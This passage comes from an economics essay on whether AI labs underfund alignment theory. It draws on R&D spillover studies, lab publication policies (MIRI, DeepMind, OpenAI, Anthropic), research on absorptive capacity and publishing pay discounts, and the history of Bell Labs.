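| Patents | 35% | 23% |

By 1994, managers rated secrecy well above patents for protecting both products and processes. Because many companies pay for research that they protect in ways other than patents, the fact that a theorem can't be patented is weaker evidence of underfunding than it may seem.

Both surveys, however, covered manufacturers and asked about products and processes that were ready to use. The nearest equivalent in AI is a training technique, which a lab can use privately and profit from immediately. Lead time is worth much less for a theorem about future systems, because a lab that proves one two years before its rivals gains nothing from the lead unless it can use the theorem within those two years.

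### What AI organizations share and withhold

The clearest example of secret alignment theory comes from a nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early work on agent foundations. MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that it would keep most of its new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

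MIRI had no product to protect. One of its concerns was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which ideas would do so. MIRI considered whether alignment theory might resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic computes with upper and lower bounds, so users know how large an error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want to distribute any result of that kind widely. Probability theory does not by itself let a computer recognize a cat in a picture, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. If alignment theory were like that, publishing it might speed up AI development.

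MIRI's other reasons concerned the work itself. Researchers who expected to publish held back from ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing with outsiders. Writing for outsiders also took time, and MIRI thought few of them would benefit from half-finished ideas. It acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with researchers elsewhere, and that useful findings would eventually "need to go out into the world".

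Two years later, MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had made too little progress and that it was changing course. Secrecy may have played no part in this, but outsiders could not check the unpublished work, so they could not learn from its failures or judge whether MIRI was right to abandon it.

Commercial motives are more prominent at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. The scientists said the company wanted to protect its lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the *Financial Times* also described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and reluctance to release papers that made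 the company's Gemini models look worse or less safe than rivals'.

DeepMind still published the world-model theorem that year. One paper is weak evidence about a policy, but these rules are unlikely to restrict abstract theory, because a theorem about agents in general does not make Gemini look bad and a competitor cannot quickly use it in a product.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits it to "providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work). In the Charter, OpenAI predicts that safety and security concerns will lead it to publish less of its research in general, but will make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

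In a newer and less specific statement, *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), says that the company must "continue to do great work on technical alignment" and expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AI developers on serious alignment problems. He does not repeat the Charter's words about sharing safety research. OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, so the omission may mean only that Altman was writing about other things.

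Reports from inside OpenAI are mixed. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former employee who wrote in 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished, and another who said that its now-disbanded Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* covers complaints about limits on economic and policy research, which is more politically awkward for an AI company than theorems are, and includes the company's defense of its economics team.

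Anthropic has said that it decides case by case whether to publish research in any area, weighing the expected benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up AI development. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that an Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. Another Anthropic researcher later said that researchers were generally very free to publish, but that teams weighed a result's usefulness against the work of writing it up.

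The time required may explain more unpublished safety work than commercial strategy does. The essay's author is confident that labs keep some safety research to themselves but much less sure why, and thinks the reasons are probably mostly ordinary, such as the effort involved or the results being minor. But the essay cites a worrying precedent in another industry. A 2025 study of self-driving car companies found that some withheld crash data because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

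Labs are more guarded about their models than about their theories. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside testers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A tester may learn how a particular commercial system works, which a theorist who has never seen the system could not reveal.

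Labs can also share research only with each other, which makes it what economists call a club good, nonrival but excludable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to exchange information about attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Cooperation is easy in this case because all three want to stop the copying. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests using the forum for safety research as well, since a company might show rivals a result that it would not want to publish. Sharing through the forum would still exclude university theorists.

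### Why a published proof may not be free to use

Publishing a result does not guarantee that others can use it. Michel Callon, a French sociologist, argued in *Is Science a Public Good?* (1994) that a scientific statement is useless without the people, skills and equipment needed to apply it. A company that lacks them must acquire them, so published science is not free in practice. Callon still favored public support for science because he thought it preserves a variety of ideas that markets would narrow.

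Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and have trouble writing down. *Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (Zucker, Darby and Brewer, 1998) identified 327 "star" scientists around the world who had published many discoveries of genetic sequences, and compared where the American stars worked with where and when biotechnology firms began. Firms tended to start near actively publishing stars, even after accounting for strong local universities and other economic conditions. The papers were available everywhere, but the techniques were hard to learn without working beside someone who knew them. The study calls this "natural excludability", and it fades as more people learn the technique.

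Readers can get more of what they need from a proof than from a description of a laboratory technique. A competent mathematician can check every step without visiting the author, and Cifuentes could extend the world-model theorem from outside DeepMind. Using a theorem to make an AI system safer is harder, because someone must judge whether the theorem's assumptions fit the system and what to change if they do not.

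MIRI's experience suggests that this knowledge can be difficult to convey. In 2016 its researchers published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Two years later, MIRI wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using the method and were not meant to. MIRI valued the work because it had made its own researchers less confused about reasoning under uncertainty, and it said that readers of its papers often misunderstood why it wanted the results. MIRI was making this argument to justify publishing less, so it had a motive to play down what readers gained.

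Stiglitz counts the cost of learning as part of transmitting a public good, while Callon takes it as a reason to doubt that the good was public. Either way, if a theorem is worth $1 million to a rival that must spend $400,000 on a mathematician's time to use it, the rival gains $600,000. Tacit knowledge reduces the spillover and gives the original lab a head start, but rivals still benefit unless the cost of learning exceeds the theorem's value to them. Firms that already employ researchers may spend less on learning.

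### Law, ideas and the decision to publish

Whether a theorem's producer can keep others from using it depends on the nature of ideas, patent law, and whether the theorem has become public. Once people have read a proof, it is impractical to take it back, and patent law lets them use it without paying. Legislators could change that law, as they have for drugs, whose formulas are public but which competitors may not sell until the patent expires. Enforcement would be harder for theorems, because a researcher can use one without leaving evidence. A theorem is excludable until its producer publishes it or someone leaks it, so the second step of the public-good argument holds fully only for theory that labs decide to publish.

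Keeping a safety result secret wastes most of its value. In the four-lab example, the theory was worth 200 to society when all the labs used it. If each lab accounts for a quarter of that value, the theory is worth only 50 when one lab keeps it secret. The loss is greater if an accident at any one lab could harm everyone, because the labs without the result would remain as dangerous as before.

Secrecy can still encourage research. When the labs competed and had to publish, they spent only 0.25 in total, and the resulting theory was worth 50. If each lab kept its results secret, its work would no longer help its rivals, and it would spend 4 on its own program. The four programs together would cost 16 and be worth 200, if each lab could discover the same theorems independently. A funder outside the labs could get the same 200 for 4 by paying for the theorems once and publishing them.

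## Econometric studies: how much of research's value leaks to other firms

The four-lab example used invented numbers for how much one lab's research is worth to the others. Economists have estimated such numbers for thousands of American companies from their patents, sales, scientific papers and stock-market values. These estimates show how far the social return to ordinary corporate research exceeds the private return, and whether firms publish less when competitors use their findings.

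### Knowledge gained and sales lost

A company's research can affect other companies in two opposite ways. Some learn from its results and become more productive, while others lose sales because its products have improved. If a study measured only the net effect, the two could cancel out and the research would seem to have no effect on other companies.

The two effects also have opposite implications for policy. When a firm's research produces knowledge that helps other firms, society gains a benefit that the firm ignores. Sales the firm takes from a rival benefit the firm but not society, because the rival loses them. If lost sales were the larger effect, firms would do too much research, as in an arms race.

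Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the two effects by using the fact that firms with similar technology often have different customers. In an example from a 2010 draft of the paper, IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel all patented in similar fields, but only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola in semiconductors. Research at Intel could therefore help Apple without taking Apple's customers.

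To measure technological closeness, the economists calculated what share of each firm's patents fell into each of several hundred classes. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of two firms' patents in class i, their closeness is

Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Two firms' technological closeness is 1 if they have the same mix of patents and 0 if they have no patent classes in common. Suppose one firm has half its patents in chips and half in displays, and another has all its patents in chips. Their closeness is 0.5/√0.5, or about 0.71. If the second firm has accumulated $100 million of research and development (R&D), it adds about $71 million to the pool of knowledge the first might learn from. The same formula, applied to each firm's sales in different industries, measures how directly two firms compete.

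The economists then compared these two pools with each firm's market value, patents, productivity and R&D spending between 1981 and 2001. A scientific breakthrough can lead every firm in a field to do more research and also make them all more productive, even if none learns from the others. To address this problem, the economists used changes in federal and state tax credits. A tax credit makes research cheaper for a firm's neighbors without making the science more promising, so if the firm becomes more productive afterward, the neighbors' research is a likelier cause.

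### Social and private returns

Bloom and his coauthors concluded that knowledge spillovers were much larger than the effect of lost sales. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) repeated the analysis with more firms and data through 2015, though its patent data ended in 2006. In the new data, a 10 percent increase in R&D by technologically close firms was associated with a rise of about 3 percent in a firm's market value, and the same increase by product rivals with a fall of about 0.9 percent.

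The estimated returns changed between versions.

| Version | Sample | Social return | Private return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 draft | US firms, 1981–2001 | 38% | 20% |
| 2013 article | 705 US firms, 1981–2001 | 55% | 21% |
| 2019 update | 1,985 US firms, 1985–2015 | 58% | 14% |

In the 2019 update, an extra dollar of accumulated R&D raises output across the economy by about 58 cents a year, and the firm that pays for it gets about 14 cents. The calculation needs four numbers. The typical firm has $2.345 of annual sales for each dollar of accumulated R&D. Its output rises by 0.015 percent when its own R&D rises by 1 percent, and by 0.231 percent when the R&D of technologically close firms rises by 1 percent. Its market value falls by 0.086 percent when its rivals' R&D rises by 1 percent. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of this loss is lost output and the rest is lower prices. So

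social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 0.577

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 0.136

The second formula includes sales taken from rivals, which are a real gain to the firm and account for 10 of the 14 cents. A published theorem takes few sales from rivals, because they can use it too. If we leave out the captured sales and change nothing else, the private return falls to 3.5 percent and the social return stays at 58 percent, a ratio of about 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. This is only a rough guide, because the 0.015 is an imprecise estimate and a lab's theorists may attract customers in other ways. Still, it suggests that the average understates the gap for research that rivals can use as easily as its producer. The adjustment doesn't suit research that makes one company's chatbot better than another's, since captured sales may be most of its reward.

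Both returns rest on the strong assumptions that all firms are the same size and equally connected to each other, and that the estimated relationships are causal. When Lucking and colleagues used the tax credits to isolate the causal effect, the estimated benefit of neighbors' research to a firm's market value fell by two-thirds. But the social return depends on the benefit to productivity instead, and the tax-credit estimate of that benefit was slightly larger than the ordinary one. With the tax-credit estimates, the two formulas give a social return of about 70 percent and a private return of about 13 percent.

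The returns were also fairly stable over time. Based on national figures for output and R&D, the social return fell from 64 percent in 1985 to 61 percent in 2015, while the private return rose from 15 to 18 percent. In the stock-market data, knowledge spillovers appeared about 50 percent larger during the period from 1995 to 2004, which Lucking and colleagues attribute to investors' enthusiasm for research-heavy firms around the dot-com boom.

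How much more firms should spend depends on both the fourfold gap in returns and how quickly the return to each extra dollar falls as spending rises. If benefits grew with the logarithm of spending, firms would have to spend about four times as much to close the gap. If benefits grew with the square root, as in the main version of the four-lab example, firms would have to spend about 18 times as much. Bloom and his coauthors found a smaller gap in their 2010 draft and estimated that the best amount of R&D was two to three times the actual amount.

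In the 2019 data, firms tended to spend more on R&D relative to their sales when their rivals did more of it. This fits poorly with the four-lab example, in which a lab cuts its own spending when others pay for theory. The pattern is unsurprising for most R&D, since a firm that falls behind loses customers, but it is less clear that a lab would hire more theorists because a rival had.

Recent studies of publicly funded research also find high social returns. Innovation Growth Lab cites estimates that £1 of R&D investment can generate £5 to £20 of social value, and causal evidence that public R&D outside defense has a gross social return of 140 to 210 percent. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) warns that cutting such funding to reduce a government deficit could damage productivity and growth more than earlier rounds of deficit reduction did. But these returns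 come from research that governments chose to fund in areas such as health and energy. The returns to mathematics about future AI systems could be much higher or much lower.

### Do firms publish less when rivals use their science?

The studies of returns combine research with development, the work of turning findings into products. Development accounts for most corporate R&D spending, and firms can protect much of what it produces with patents or secrecy. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer focused on published science, which is closer to alignment theory, in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (*American Economic Review*, 2021).

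The economists studied 3,807 listed American manufacturers that did some R&D and held at least one patent between 1980 and 2015. They matched these firms with about 800,000 scientific papers by the firms' employees and 1.3 million patents. When a patent cited one of these papers, they counted the citation as internal use if the patent belonged to the same firm and as a leak if it belonged to another. They gave leaks more weight the more closely the two firms competed.

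Citations are an imperfect sign of use, since a patent attorney may cite a paper the inventors never used. But the economists checked them against the 1994 survey of industrial laboratories by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh. Firms whose patents cited more corporate papers had reported in the survey that other companies' findings were more important to their projects.

Among firms with at least one cited paper, other companies' patents cited a firm's papers an average of 8.6 times a year, and the firm's own patents cited them 3.9 times. Weighting by how closely the companies competed reduced the 8.6 to 3.1, so much of the leaked knowledge went to companies that posed little threat. Leaks and internal use also tended to involve the same papers. Papers that a firm used itself received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, and the rest received 0.1. A firm that published only papers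 its rivals would ignore would therefore publish little that it could use itself.

Arora and colleagues then asked whether these citations predict how many papers a firm publishes two years later. They compared each firm with itself at other times, which removes permanent differences between firms, such as scientific culture. Firms published more after using their own science and less after rivals used it. In the main estimates, 10 percent more citations by rivals went with about 1.5 percent fewer papers, and 10 percent more internal citations went with a little under 1 percent more papers.

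For an average firm, one more citation by a rival was associated with 0.21 fewer papers a year, and one more internal citation with 0.33 more, so it took 0.64 internal citations to offset one by a rival. The average rival in this calculation has a closeness of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. For a rival in exactly the same business, one more citation would be associated with 0.73 fewer papers a year, and it would take about two internal citations to offset it. Frontier labs are probably nearer to this second case, because they sell similar chatbots and coding tools to many of the same customers.

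Firms published more when their patents cited their own papers from the previous five years, and when the citing patents were valuable. Citations to older papers, or from minor patents, did not have this effect. Arora and colleagues infer that research managers have to show that their work is useful to the company's inventors. Theorists who study systems that nobody has built would struggle to show this within five years.

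Stock-market investors similarly valued a firm's science more highly when its own patents used it, and less highly when rivals' patents did. This is evidence against the view that publishing benefits a firm by advertising its quality to customers, regulators and recruits. If advertising were the main effect, citations by rivals would confirm the firm's quality and raise its value. The advertising benefit may still exist, but on average it was too small to outweigh the harm from helping competitors.

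The same data support the claim that competitors benefit from published research. A firm's market value was higher when its rivals had published more papers and lower when they had obtained more patents. A firm can use its rivals' papers for free, but their patents can block its own inventions or signal that a competing product is coming.

The evidence for cause and effect is weaker. A promising new field might lead a firm to publish more and its rivals to cite it more, which would hide the harm from leaks. Arora and colleagues therefore also used tax credits, which make R&D cheaper for rivals and so lead them to patent more and cite more of the firm's papers. This method roughly doubled the estimated drop in a firm's papers when rivals' citations rise by 10 percent, from 0.8 percent to the 1.5 percent given above.

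But cheaper R&D also makes rivals more competitive in general, which could lead a firm to cut its research even if its rivals learned nothing from that research. This objection applies less to the smaller estimate, because it barely changes when the economists account for rivals' total R&D. They do not claim their estimates are causal, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

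Leaks may help explain why American companies publish less than they used to. Relative to sales, the firms in the sample published about 60 percent fewer papers by the end of the period. *The risk of research* (American Economic Association, 2021) reports that a firm's own patents and its rivals' patents were equally likely to cite its research in 1990, but by 2015 the rivals' patents were twice as likely to do so. Arora and colleagues calculate that the growth in rivals' citations could account for about half of the decline in publishing. Firms' growing use of their own research partly offset this effect, so the two changes together could account for up to 40 percent of the decline.

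It is unclear why leaks grew, but faster communication is one possibility. The decline was smallest in the life sciences, where patents are strongest, and larger in fields such as information technology. If weak patents are part of the reason, alignment theory, which nobody can patent, should be especially vulnerable to leaks.

### Basic research and uniform subsidies

Basic research can benefit industries that the firm doing it has never entered, as well as the firm's competitors. In an early version of *Back to Basics*, Serrano-Velarde, Hanley and Akcigit (2012) explain that a major advance may have uses in several industries, but these take time to appear, so the firm that made the advance cannot exploit them all. Nelson made a similar argument in 1959.

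Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2021) built a model of an economy in which private firms do both basic and applied research and a public sector does basic research. They estimated it with data on French firms' research spending. In the model, the two kinds of research can differ in how much they spill over and to whom, so they could use it to test policies that treat both kinds alike.

One such policy is a tax credit that pays the same share of all R&D. Suppose a firm spends $90 million on applied research and $10 million on basic research. A 20 percent credit gives it $18 million for applied research and only $2 million for basic research, which it underfunds more. The article's main finding is that uniform subsidies can worsen the economy's allocation of research by paying too much for applied work. Akcigit and colleagues find larger gains from policies that support public basic research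 and help firms use it.

A government that subsidized all AI safety research at the same rate could make a similar mistake. Most of the money would go to the largest safety programs. If those programs mainly improve current products, as in Tsoy's model of chatbot safety, labs already have a commercial reason to pay for them. A subsidy for theory alone would avoid this, though labs might then relabel other work as theory.

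Economists at the International Monetary Fund, whose work SSTI summarizes, suggest that funding basic research only in universities and public laboratories may be inefficient because it does not account for how public and private research support each other. They favor subsidizing basic research and encouraging closer cooperation between the public and private sectors.

### Applying the estimates to alignment theory

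These studies measure profits, patents and output, so if a theorem prevented an AI system from harming people outside the industry, the benefit would not appear in any of the estimates above. In the four-lab example, theory was worth 16√G to the labs together and 84√G to everyone else. We can learn something from these studies about the first amount and very little about the second. Their estimates of the social return are therefore likely to be too low for safety research that works, but they are too high for theory that never helps anyone build a safer system.

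The data also come from companies that patent. In the first two studies, a firm's patents determine its technological neighbors, so a group of theorists with no patents would have none. In the study of corporate science, patents in the sample cited only about 70,000 of the 800,000 papers. A lab could use a theorem to decide how to train its next model without ever citing it in a patent. Arora and colleagues found that firms with more papers also obtained more patents, even after accounting for citations. They suggest that science can guide inventors toward better projects without contributing directly to an invention. Much of the value of agent theory, if it has any, would probably come from guiding later work in this way.

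An average over thousands of firms may also be a poor guide to a field with only a handful. In the 2010 draft, Bloom and his coauthors examined computers, pharmaceuticals and telecommunications separately and found that returns varied widely. They found knowledge spillovers in all three industries, but sales lost to rivals in only two. They also found that smaller firms generate less social benefit per dollar because they tend to work in technological niches, where few others can use their results. Frontier labs are in the opposite position because they all train similar models by similar methods.

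A concentrated industry can also do more research than the averages suggest. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, studied American firms in the 1920s and 1930s, when American universities lagged behind the scientific frontier. Firms near the frontier that relied on neglected disciplines were likely to invest in research, especially if they were large and had few competitors, because they could keep more of the benefit. Frontier AI is a concentrated industry and alignment theory is a small academic field, so the comparison gives some reason to expect labs to pay for some of it themselves. But those firms needed the missing science for their inventions, while a lab can sell its current models without agent theory.

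With so few labs, the beliefs of individual managers also matter more. An executive who loves or distrusts mathematics has almost no effect on the average in a sample of 3,807 firms, but at one of four labs could change the industry's total spending on theory by a large fraction, whatever the size of the spillovers.

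## Studies of companies that do basic research, and what they gain

Some companies pay for basic research even though other firms can use the results. The economist Zvi Griliches reported in 1986 that large American manufacturers tended to be more productive if they devoted a larger share of their R&D to basic research. But successful firms can also afford more basic research, so this pattern doesn't show that the research made them more productive. Other economists have looked for specific benefits that a company keeps even after it publishes its results, and their work suggests what an AI lab could gain from hosting alignment theorists.

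### Better products and better decisions

According to AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg saw basic research in 1990 as a very long-term investment for firms. It suits established firms that can plan far ahead, and start-ups whose investors will accept a high risk for a chance at a large payoff.

One possible benefit is being first to use a discovery. DuPont hired the chemist Wallace Carothers in 1928 to do fundamental research on long-chain molecules, and it was selling nylon stockings just over a decade later. Other chemists could read what Carothers published, but DuPont had a head start and a patent on nylon.

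A lab can gain in this way only from theory that soon changes a product. If its theorists proved that a coding assistant would never delete a customer's files, the lab could advertise that guarantee before its rivals matched it. Agent theory about systems that nobody has built offers no such opportunity.

Rosenberg also argued that basic research helps a firm choose its applied projects and interpret the results. This benefit can be large even when the theory is public. Suppose a lab spends $100 million a year on safety experiments and $3 million on theorists. The theorists pay for themselves if their advice makes the experiments 3 percent more productive, perhaps by showing that one approach cannot work. Rivals can read the published theorems but don't get the theorists' advice on their own experiments.

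Theorists who study labs' current training methods are best placed to give such advice. Agent theorists are less well placed if Altair is right that existing models do not display what their theory is about. They might still help a lab decide which long-term research to start.

Some of Rosenberg's other explanations involve no plan to do basic research. Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, was looking for the source of static in radio telephone calls when he detected radio waves from the Milky Way, which began radio astronomy. Researchers may also pursue a basic question for their own reasons rather than their employer's. AI labs will probably get some theory by accident too, but a company that merely tolerates such work has little reason to build a group around it.

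Basic research may signal competence to buyers who can't judge a product directly, especially when the main buyer is a government. A lab that wants government contracts might therefore benefit from employing respected theorists. But Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's study of manufacturers suggests that the harm from helping rivals outweighs such benefits on average.

### Learning from outside research

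Rosenberg thought a firm may have to take part in a scientific community to keep up with it. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, built a model on a similar idea, assuming that firms do research both to invent things and to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows.

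The core of the 1989 model is an equation for a firm's useful knowledge, z:

z = M + γ(θR + T)

Here M is the firm's own research and R is its rivals' research. A fraction θ of the rivals' research leaks out, and T is the knowledge available from universities and other sources outside the industry. The firm can use only a fraction γ of all this outside knowledge, and γ rises as the firm does more of its own research.

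Earlier models in effect assumed that every firm could use leaked research without effort. In those models, more leakage reduces research, because a firm's spending helps its rivals. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, leakage also gives a firm a reason to do research, because there is more to learn from its rivals and it has to do research of its own to learn it.

For example, suppose an extra dollar of research would produce findings worth 90 cents to a firm. If nothing leaks, the firm won't spend the dollar. If findings leak, the firm loses 20 cents because its rivals benefit, but doing the research also lets it use 40 cents' worth of its rivals' findings. The dollar now returns $1.10, so the firm spends it. If the firm could use only 10 cents' worth of its rivals' findings, leakage would lower the return to 80 cents, as the older models predicted. Spillovers can therefore raise or lower a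 firm's research spending, depending on how much it can learn from its rivals and how much research of its own it must do to learn it.

Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory by comparing R&D spending, as a share of sales, with survey measures of the outside knowledge available in each field. Firms spent more where outside knowledge was more relevant and where spillovers were higher, according to AcaWiki's *Absorptive capacity*. The results fit the theory, but they could also arise because fields with more promising ideas attract more research money and generate more spillovers, even if firms can learn from others without effort.

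These results are compatible with the finding that firms publish less when rivals use their science. A firm can build absorptive capacity with research it never publishes. It has a reason to publish if publishing improves its access to outside scientists.

Cockburn and Henderson (1998), in *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, examined how drug companies gain access to publicly funded research. Companies did basic research in-house and rewarded scientists for publishing. Some also had extensive ties to the wider scientific community, which Cockburn and Henderson measured by counting papers that company scientists wrote with publicly funded researchers. Companies with more of these ties performed better at discovering drugs. It is uncertain whether the ties improved performance, because academics may prefer to work with companies that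 are already good at drug discovery.

Employing alignment theorists helps a lab understand and use outside research, an ability called absorptive capacity, but this may justify hiring only a few. Suppose outside theory would be worth V million dollars to a lab that understood all of it, and a lab that spends M million dollars on theorists understands a fraction M/(M + 1) of it. The lab's best choice is then M = √V − 1.

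| Value of outside theory if fully understood ($ million) | Lab's spending on theorists ($ million) | Share the lab can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 16 | 3 | 75% |
| 100 | 9 | 90% |

When outside theory is worth $16 million, the lab spends $3 million, which might pay for half a dozen theorists, and gains access to $12 million worth of theory. Returns diminish quickly beyond that. If proofs were easier to understand, so that spending $M million let the lab use a fraction M/(M + 0.25) of the theory, it would spend only $1.75 million and could use seven-eighths of it.

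A lab also has alternatives to running its own theory group. In *Basic Research, Applied Research and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries*, Lim (2000) studied several ways companies develop absorptive capacity. An AI lab could pay a professor to consult for it, or hire a theorist after a result begins to look useful. But a lab that waits risks not noticing when a result becomes useful. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm that doesn't invest in a field early may struggle to build expertise in it later.

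If labs employ theorists mainly to learn from outside research, outside funding could lead labs to spend more on theorists. In the table above, a grant that raised the value of outside theory from $4 million to $16 million would lead a lab to triple its spending on theorists. In the four-lab example, by contrast, labs cut their own budgets when a foundation paid for theory. Which effect is larger depends on whether a lab's theorists mostly produce results that outsiders could have produced or mostly help the lab use outsiders' results.

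### Lower pay in exchange for publishing

Scientists may accept lower pay if their employer lets them publish. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) measures this using a survey of PhD biologists who were looking for permanent research jobs, many of them finishing postdoctoral fellowships. The sample covers 166 research job offers made to 66 biologists, each of whom had received at least two.

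Stern compared the job offers that each scientist had received, because comparing the pay of different scientists would be misleading. The most talented tend to get both higher pay and more freedom to publish. Across the whole sample, salaries were about the same whether or not the employer allowed publishing. Among offers to the same person, employers who allowed publishing offered about 25 percent less on average.

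The discount remained when Stern accounted for the type of employer, stock options and chances of promotion. It was smaller, and the evidence for it was weaker, without the academic offers. More than 90 percent of offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on comparing them with roughly a dozen that did not. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, reports that the discount was about 20 percent in the version published in 2004, which used 164 offers from 66 people.

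Williams also points out that scientists may want to publish for career reasons, since papers show their ability to future employers. *The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that the extra pay they would need to give up publishing varied widely, and some would give it up for nothing. Those who saw papers mainly as a way to get jobs needed less extra pay than those who wanted to advance knowledge, and more able scientists needed more.

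Both surveys cover life scientists, but AI companies also appear to think that publishing helps them recruit. Apple, which had been unusually secretive about its research, announced in December 2016 that its AI researchers could publish. The announcement doesn't show how much pay AI researchers would give up to be able to publish. Alignment theorists who want everyone to build safer systems might resemble the biologists who wanted to advance knowledge, and so require a lot more money to work without publishing. But they might accept secrecy if they thought publication was dangerous, as MIRI's researchers did.

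The discount makes theory cheaper for a lab but no more useful. Theorists need little besides salaries, so suppose a 20 percent discount cuts the cost of theory by 20 percent. In the simplest version of the four-lab example, the labs would then buy 6.25 units of theory instead of 4. If the discount exists because theorists enjoy publishing, theory is also cheaper for society, and the best amount rises from 2,500 units to about 3,906, so the labs still provide only 1/625 of it.

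A lab might save more on its other employees. In Stern's survey, job offers with higher pay tended to rank lower for the quality of the research environment and the freedom to choose projects. Of the 53 people who ranked their offers, only 16 said the best-paid job also offered the most freedom. If a lab has 1,000 researchers who earn $1 million each, and they would accept half a percent less to work alongside good theorists, the lab saves $5 million a year, enough to pay ten theorists $500,000 each. But the lab could probably get much of this benefit by letting its machine-learning researchers publish, without hiring any alignment theorists.

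Henderson and Cockburn estimated in 1994 that drug companies with strong incentives to publish had about 40 percent higher research productivity. Stern calculated that the pay discount could explain a large part of this gain. If salaries are two-thirds of research costs, a 20 percent discount cuts the research cost per scientist by about 13 percent, so the same budget pays for about 15 percent more scientists. This is nearly two-fifths of the gain, and these companies may also attract better scientists. Learning from academics may therefore explain less of their success than it first appears to.

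A company may have to let scientists choose their own questions if it wants to pay them less. A 2008 model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein, which Williams explains, starts from this tradeoff. In the model, university scientists accept lower pay because they control their own work, but they may spend their time on problems with no economic value. A firm pays more but can tell its scientists what to do.

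Suppose a drug will be worth $10 billion if research succeeds at each of ten stages, and each stage has an even chance of success. Ignoring the cost of the research, the project is worth about $10 million at the start and $5 billion when one stage remains. At the last stage, salaries are trivial compared with the cost of scientists working on the wrong problem, so a firm should be in charge. At the first stage, cheap labor matters more, which favors a university.

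Much of agent theory is at an early stage by this standard. A lab that gives its theorists academic freedom can pay them academic salaries, but it has little control over whether their work will help the lab. If it tells them what to prove, it has to pay them more, and it may choose badly when nobody knows which approach will succeed.

### Bell Labs and the decline of corporate science

Bell Labs is the most famous company laboratory that did basic research. It belonged to AT&T, whose Bell System provided most American telephone service. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of its local ones. AT&T's telephone companies bought equipment only from its manufacturing company, Western Electric, which made more than 90 percent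 of telecommunications equipment.

When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would be useful for communication. The company expected basic research to eventually benefit some part of such a large business. In 1950 the laboratory employed about 6,000 people, a third of them professional scientists and engineers, including four future winners of the Nobel Prize in physics. Its researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell.

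They also produced theory. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published information theory, which shows how much information a noisy channel can carry without error. Anyone could use the mathematics, but AT&T ran the largest network it applied to. The equivalent in alignment would be if only one company trained AI models and it published a theorem about training.

Even so, AT&T had no use for much of what its scientists discovered. An investigation in 1934 found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and was using only 4,225 of the inventions. By 1956, 58 percent of its patents applied mainly to industries other than telecommunications.

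The US government sued AT&T in 1949 for monopolizing the equipment market. A 1956 settlement forced the company to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free and barred it from entering other industries. Watzinger and colleagues found that other companies' patents cited these patents about 17 percent more often over the next five years. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase, and all of it was outside telecommunications, where AT&T still controlled the market.

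Bell's own inventors built slightly less on its patents after the settlement. Watzinger and colleagues think the decline was small probably because AT&T was a regulated monopoly. Regulators set telephone prices to cover the company's approved costs and provide a return on its investment, so AT&T could recover much of its research spending from telephone customers. The settlement did shift the laboratory's work toward telecommunications, the only business in which AT&T could still profit from its research.

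Protected income may therefore have mattered more to Bell Labs than owning its discoveries. If so, a frontier lab could fund theory it cannot patent if it had secure funding and its managers wanted the theory.

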